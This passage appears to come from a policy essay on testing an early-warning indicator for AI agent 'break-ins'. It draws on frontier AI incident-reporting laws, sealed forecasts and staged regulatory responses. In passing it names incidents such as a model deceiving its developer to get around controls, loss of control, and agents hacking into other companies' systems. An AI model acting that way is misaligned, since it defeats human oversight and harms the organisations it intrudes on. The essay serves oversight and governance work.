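- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
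- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. So the first annual summary could list no incidents even if several similar break-ins had happened.

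The required reports also lack the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate. Developers must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but they don't have to give the number of sessions. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and California encourages but doesn't require reports about smaller ones.

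Even a complete summary would be hard to match with the sealed forecasts, because both states will publish anonymous totals. A researcher might learn that four incidents happened in a year, but not whether they happened at developers with an alarm. California can pass the full reports to other state agencies, so an agency could run the trial, but companies' trade secrets may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

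Most other countries have weaker incident reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. For now, a trial would depend on developers agreeing to supply records of both their sessions and their incidents.

### Is it safe to wait for proof?

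The trial can't finish its first stage until eight break-ins have happened. That may be tolerable for minor break-ins, but nobody would accept eight catastrophes to validate an indicator meant to prevent them.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI changes so quickly that governments which act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. It argues that California's law should ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. The law probably will do so for incidents that cause injuries, but it misses most break-ins, so it can't do much to validate an indicator of them.

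Acting on an untested alarm can also waste a lot of work. If each alarm stopped a developer's agents for a month, the ten developers would together lose 12 months of work a year. Seven of every eight stoppages would be unnecessary if the indicator was useful, and 39 of every 40 if it was worthless. The stoppages would also prevent some events, making it harder to tell whether the indicator was useful.

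*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. A government that chose one sign too early might neglect a better one.

### Using an indicator before it is proved

How much an alarm should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely the indicator is to work. The table combines two cases, a useful indicator that catches half of events and a worthless one, weighted by how likely someone thinks each is.

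| Belief that the indicator works | Risk of an event after an alarm | Risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

By the cost-loss rule, someone who is 10 per cent confident and could avoid a $10 million loss should use the alarm to decide whether to take a precaution only if the precaution costs between about $240,000 and $350,000.

An untested indicator can still help direct work that people would do anyway. If a regulator has one team of inspectors and ten developers to watch, it loses little by sending the team to whichever developer the indicator flags. Rules fixed before the trial starts could then allow stronger responses as evidence for the indicator builds up.

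| Evidence so far | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Inspectors visit that developer first, and it keeps detailed records for longer |
| Alarms preceded at least four of the first eight events | For one month, a person must approve each agent's access to outside systems |
| The indicator improved on the benchmarks | The developer delays releasing more capable agents |

The second step requires four catches, although three would pass the test against chance. Three catches and five misses would raise someone's confidence from 10 per cent to only 42 per cent, while four catches and four misses would raise it to 87 per cent.

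Developers should act on direct evidence of danger without waiting for an alarm. If an agent is already inside another company's systems, that is reason to shut it down, whatever the monthly rate. The World Internet Conference report recommends setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and keeping the ability to hand control to a human, reduce the system's functions, roll it back or shut it down.

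Provisional use also needs an end date, because officials may keep an untested alarm out of habit. The regulator should drop the indicator if it catches no more than one of the first eight events in the sealed months. A useful indicator would catch so few only 3.5 per cent of the time.
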